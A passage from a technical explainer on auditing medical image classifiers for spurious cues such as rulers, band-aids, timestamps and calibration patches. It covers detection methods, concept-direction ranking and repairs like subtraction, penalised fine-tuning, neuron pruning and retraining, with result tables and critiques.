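| Band-aid | ResNet50 | Outlier group | Outliers | Not reported |
| Reflection | ResNet50 | Outlier group | Outliers | Not reported |
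| Skin marking | ResNet50 | Outlier group | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pacemaker | VGG16 | Outlier group | Outliers | Spread over several prototypes |
| Insertion tube | VGG16 | Group, but not an outlier | Group, but not outliers | Own prototype |

SpRAy on pixel heatmaps scattered the pictures with rulers but grouped those with black circles, probably because a circle always runs around the edge of the picture.

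PCX also found something that nobody had planted. One of its prototypes for ordinary moles relied on red skin.

Insertion tubes did not stand out as outliers, perhaps because they are common in images of healthy patients. The ECG recordings support this explanation. Half of the recordings in one class had planted noise, and these formed a group but not an outlier. PCX gave them a prototype that covered half of the class.

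The table probably makes the methods look better than they would in a blind audit. Pahde and colleagues knew which artifacts to look for, and they don't count the harmless groups that an auditor would also have to inspect. In the brightness test, they could point to the relevant neurons only because PCX had already identified them.

PCX failed to reveal the vision transformer's sensitivity to the timestamp. It found only prototypes based on valid medical features, but adding the timestamp to every test picture lowered the network's accuracy from 93% to 42%, a larger drop than for either of the other networks.

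### From a few pictures to the rest

An audit usually turns up a handful of affected pictures, but most repair methods need to know which pictures in the whole collection have the artifact. Pahde and colleagues use the confirmed pictures to find the others. They train a concept direction $h$ for the artifact in the same way as TCAV. Every other picture $x$ then gets a score:

$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

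Here $a(x)$ is the picture's list of activations in the chosen layer. Suppose the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and three unreviewed pictures have activations of (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.5). Their scores are 3.0, 2.0 and 0.7, so a person checks them in that order. The program then adds the corrected labels, trains a new direction and ranks the pictures again. This cycle repeats until the labels stop changing.

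Ranking pictures by a single neuron would be simpler, but it often works much worse. These are average precisions on unseen pictures, using the third of ResNet50's four blocks:

| Artifact | Best single neuron | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Ruler | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Black circle | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Timestamp | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Pacemaker | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Brightness | 0.92 | 1.00 |

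The neuron for pacemakers has a high AUROC of 0.94, but its average precision is 0.20. When a reviewer working down the neuron's ranked list reaches a picture with a pacemaker, on average only about one in five of the pictures checked so far has contained one.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice between a neuron and a direction. In VGG16, the average precision of the direction for pacemakers was 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one. In ResNet50's last block, a single neuron scored 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the direction.

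The rankings also revealed mistakes in the labels. Some of the highest-scoring pictures without a label for a ruler or pacemaker contained one, and another had barely visible ink on the skin. Such pictures count as errors in the measured precision, so the true precision for these artifacts may be somewhat higher.

A score based on activations is the same for every class, so Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that uses relevances. This version can distinguish classes for which a concept is an artifact from those for which it is valid.

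The direction can also locate the artifact. Starting relevance propagation from the score $s(x)$ instead of the class score produces a heatmap of the pixels responsible for $s(x)$. An auditor can use the heatmap to cut out a ruler and paste it into another picture for testing. The method worked fairly well for timestamps, with 74% of the relevance inside the correct area at the best layer. The networks responded only to the border of the black circle, so the heatmap missed most of the area a person would have marked.

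### Repairing the classifiers

Pahde and colleagues' workflow, Reveal2Revise, continues with a repair. One option is to subtract the artifact's direction from the activations whenever the network makes a prediction:

$$a'(x) = a(x) - \lambda(x)\,h$$

The amount $\lambda(x)$ can lower the picture's value along $h$ to the average for clean pictures. This needs no training. The alternative is to fine-tune the network with a penalty on $(\nabla f \cdot h)^2$, which is large when a small change along $h$ would alter the class score $f$.

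The best direction for detecting an artifact can differ from the best direction for removing it. Suppose one neuron responds to rulers and to bright lighting, and another responds only to bright lighting. A classifier detects rulers best by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, which cancels the lighting and gives the direction (1, −1). But adding a ruler changes only the first neuron, so a repair should remove (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues therefore favour repairing models with a direction based on the covariance between the activations and the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this is the difference between the average activations of images with and without the artifact.

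The table shows percent accuracy when every test picture has the artifact. The subtraction here applies only to pictures that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artifact.

| Network | Repair | Black circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fine-tuning without a penalty | 28 | 62 | 44 |
| ResNet50 | Subtraction | 60 | 92 | 76 |
| ResNet50 | Fine-tuning with the penalty | 76 | 96 | 79 |
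| Vision transformer | Fine-tuning without a penalty | 27 | 42 | 25 |
| Vision transformer | Subtraction | 30 | 42 | 32 |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuning with the penalty | 31 | 42 | 31 |

The penalty worked well for ResNet50 and barely lowered its accuracy on clean pictures. Subtracting the direction from every picture can lower accuracy because it also removes valid concepts that overlap with the artifact. It reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while the conditional version kept it at 84%.

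Neither repair helped the vision transformer much, even though the penalty reduced the network's measured sensitivity along the artifact's direction to 0.00 in all three cases. The network evidently still used the artifact in a way that the direction did not capture, so an auditor who checked only this sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the network was repaired. Penalising sensitivity to the artifact's pixels worked better, raising accuracy from 27% to 59% for the circle and from 42% to 54% for the timestamp.

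### A melanoma classifier and the ABCDE rule

Dreyer and colleagues applied SemanticLens to a VGG-16 classifier trained on ISIC2019 skin images to separate melanoma from everything else. They started from the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to spot melanoma, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. They turned each letter into phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border", "blue-white veil", "larger than 6mm" and "crusty surface". They then added phrases for other skin conditions and for spurious concepts from earlier studies, including hairs, band-aids, rulers, ink and red skin.

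The rule is more precise than a list of valid concepts for "ox", but parts of it are hard to apply to a single photograph. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists graded 100 melanoma images for asymmetry, border and colour. They did not grade change over time. They also left out diameter, because most of the images had no scale. A neuron that matches "larger than 6mm" may therefore respond to how much of the picture the lesion fills, which also depends on the magnification.

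Dreyer and colleagues matched neurons with phrases using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They took 20 concept examples per neuron instead of 30 because the test set had only 2,533 images.

Some neurons matched valid concepts, such as a blue-white veil or irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for harmless lesions. Three others were more worrying:

| Neuron | Responds to | Use in the classifier |
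|---|---|---|
| 508 | Blue band-aids | Strongly relevant to "other" |
| 272 | Red skin | Strongly relevant to "other" |
| 403 | Measurement scales | Slightly more relevant to "melanoma" |

This agrees with Pahde and colleagues' finding that a ResNet50 associated rulers with melanoma, and band-aids and red skin with ordinary moles. Two networks with different designs picked up the same cues, so the training images are the likely cause. The two audits aren't fully independent, because they share authors and both teams knew from earlier work that such artifacts were likely.

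#### Removing neurons and retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, all labelled with spurious concepts. In the other, they retrained the network after removing pictures with artifacts, which they found by checking which pictures activated the flagged neurons most. They also pasted artifacts onto random pictures during retraining, so that a band-aid or ruler no longer indicated the diagnosis.

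Both corrections improved accuracy on test pictures without artifacts. For melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues report a rise from 71.4% to 72.8%, but they don't say which correction produced it. A gain of 1.4 percentage points on clean pictures is weak evidence of whether the classifier still relies on artifacts.

In a direct test, researchers pasted real rulers and band-aids onto clean test pictures and tinted pictures red. Switching off the 40 neurons reduced the effect of these changes only slightly, whereas retraining reduced it strongly.

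The flags helped the researchers choose which artifacts to remove from the training data and which to paste in. But the 40 flagged neurons can't have been the only ones carrying information about the artifacts. Suppose a band-aid raises the score for "other" by 10, with the flagged neurons responsible for 2 and the remaining 472 for 8. Switching off the flagged neurons would then leave most of the effect. If the others share the 8 equally, each contributes only about 0.017, far too little to stand out. The audit of "ox" showed that VGG-16 does tend to spread relevance over many neurons.

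The red tint is also an imperfect test. Neuron 272 was strongly relevant to "other", so more red should make the classifier label melanomas as harmless. Instead, the tint lowered the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20%, meaning it classified harmless lesions as melanoma. The tint covered the lesion as well as the surrounding skin, and an unusual colour within the lesion is a valid sign of melanoma. Some of the remaining sensitivity to the tint may therefore be unrelated to red skin.

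The retraining results don't show that the network would ignore an artifact that the audit had missed, because the researchers tested only the kinds of artifact that they had pasted in during retraining.

### Removing pictures with coloured patches

A different way to find artifacts is to have a model describe the pictures. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, trained a vision-language model to write more distinctive descriptions. For each picture, the model writes 16 descriptions, and a version of CLIP scores them. With $v_x$ for the picture's vector and $t_c$ for the description's, the score is

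$$R(c,x) = \log\frac{\exp(t_c^\top v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c^\top v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

The sum covers all the pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity affect the score. A description scores well if it fits its own picture better than it fits the others. For example, "orange circular marker" fits only a few pictures, so it scores better than "a close-up photo", which fits many. Training then makes the model more likely to produce its higher-scoring descriptions.

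Xiang and colleagues trained the model on unlabelled photographs of wildlife and then applied it to 29,967 skin images. Its descriptions included the coloured calibration patches beside some harmless lesions.

To turn those descriptions into a filter, the researchers ranked groups of similar concepts by how well they identified a known collection of harmless lesions photographed with patches, and kept the top ten groups. The filter removed 6,463 training pictures with a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%, which implies that it correctly removed about 6,170 pictures with patches and missed about 1,230 others.

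This experiment used a simple linear classifier based on each picture's similarity to the concepts. Xiang and colleagues tested it by adding a patch to pictures of malignant lesions that it classified correctly. The patch caused errors in 74.9% of cases before filtering and 59.9% after filtering and retraining.

That is an improvement, but adding a patch still made the classifier misclassify six in ten of the malignant lesions that it had classified correctly without one. The pictures with patches left in the training data may explain part of this. Removing pictures also doesn't train a classifier to ignore patches, because the training data still contain no malignant lesions with patches. Dreyer and colleagues addressed this when retraining by pasting artifacts onto random pictures.

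### Testing audits with medical concepts

Planted artifacts show whether an audit can find a timestamp, but not whether it can identify the medical signs a classifier uses. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit could identify these signs in classifiers whose target they knew. They trained an image generator with seven settings, one for each sign on a dermatologists' checklist for melanoma. Their audit raises one setting from 0 to 1, keeps the others fixed and records how the classifier's score changes. If a classifier has learned to detect only pigment networks, changing the setting for pigment networks should affect its score most.

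The audit failed its first test because it found that a classifier meant to detect a blue-white veil responded much more to the settings for blood vessels and pigmentation than to the veil. It had probably described the classifier correctly, though, because the fault lay in the classifier's training data. Almost no images had a clear veil, so the groups labelled "high" and "low" differed far more in their blood vessels than in their veils. TCAV gave the expected answer, "veil", because its examples came from the same misleading labels.

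Rahman and colleagues then built better controls by pairing pictures that differed in one sign but were similar in the other six. The audit identified the target of all 16 new classifiers. TCAV identified 11 and failed for all four vision transformers. In another test, with labels from a second model, the audit was right for all 12 classifiers. This is limited evidence because the 12 covered only three signs, and the four classifiers for each sign had the same training pictures.

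They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. These classifiers should not have learned any medical sign, but some still showed statistically significant responses, so significance alone was not enough to identify the signs a classifier used. The size of the response was more informative. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection, by about four times as much as in the classifiers trained on shuffled labels, after adjusting for scale.

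According to the second model, the pigmentation setting changed the blue-white veil more than it changed pigmentation, so the classifiers may have responded to either sign.

### Clinicians and certified systems

Doctors have taken part in some audits. The two dermatologists who graded the 100 melanoma images compared their grades with the areas that five heatmap methods highlighted. Because the classifier had recognised every lesion as melanoma, the comparison could not show whether a band-aid would make the classifier miss a melanoma.

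Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which DeGrave and colleagues used generated images to show what changed the output of five dermatology classifiers. Dermatologists judged the changes in the images. The classifiers used pigmentation patterns within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

Rahman and colleagues also cite a test of a certified melanoma classifier. Surgical markings on the skin raised its melanoma scores and lowered its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it classifies as harmless) from 84.1% to 45.8%.
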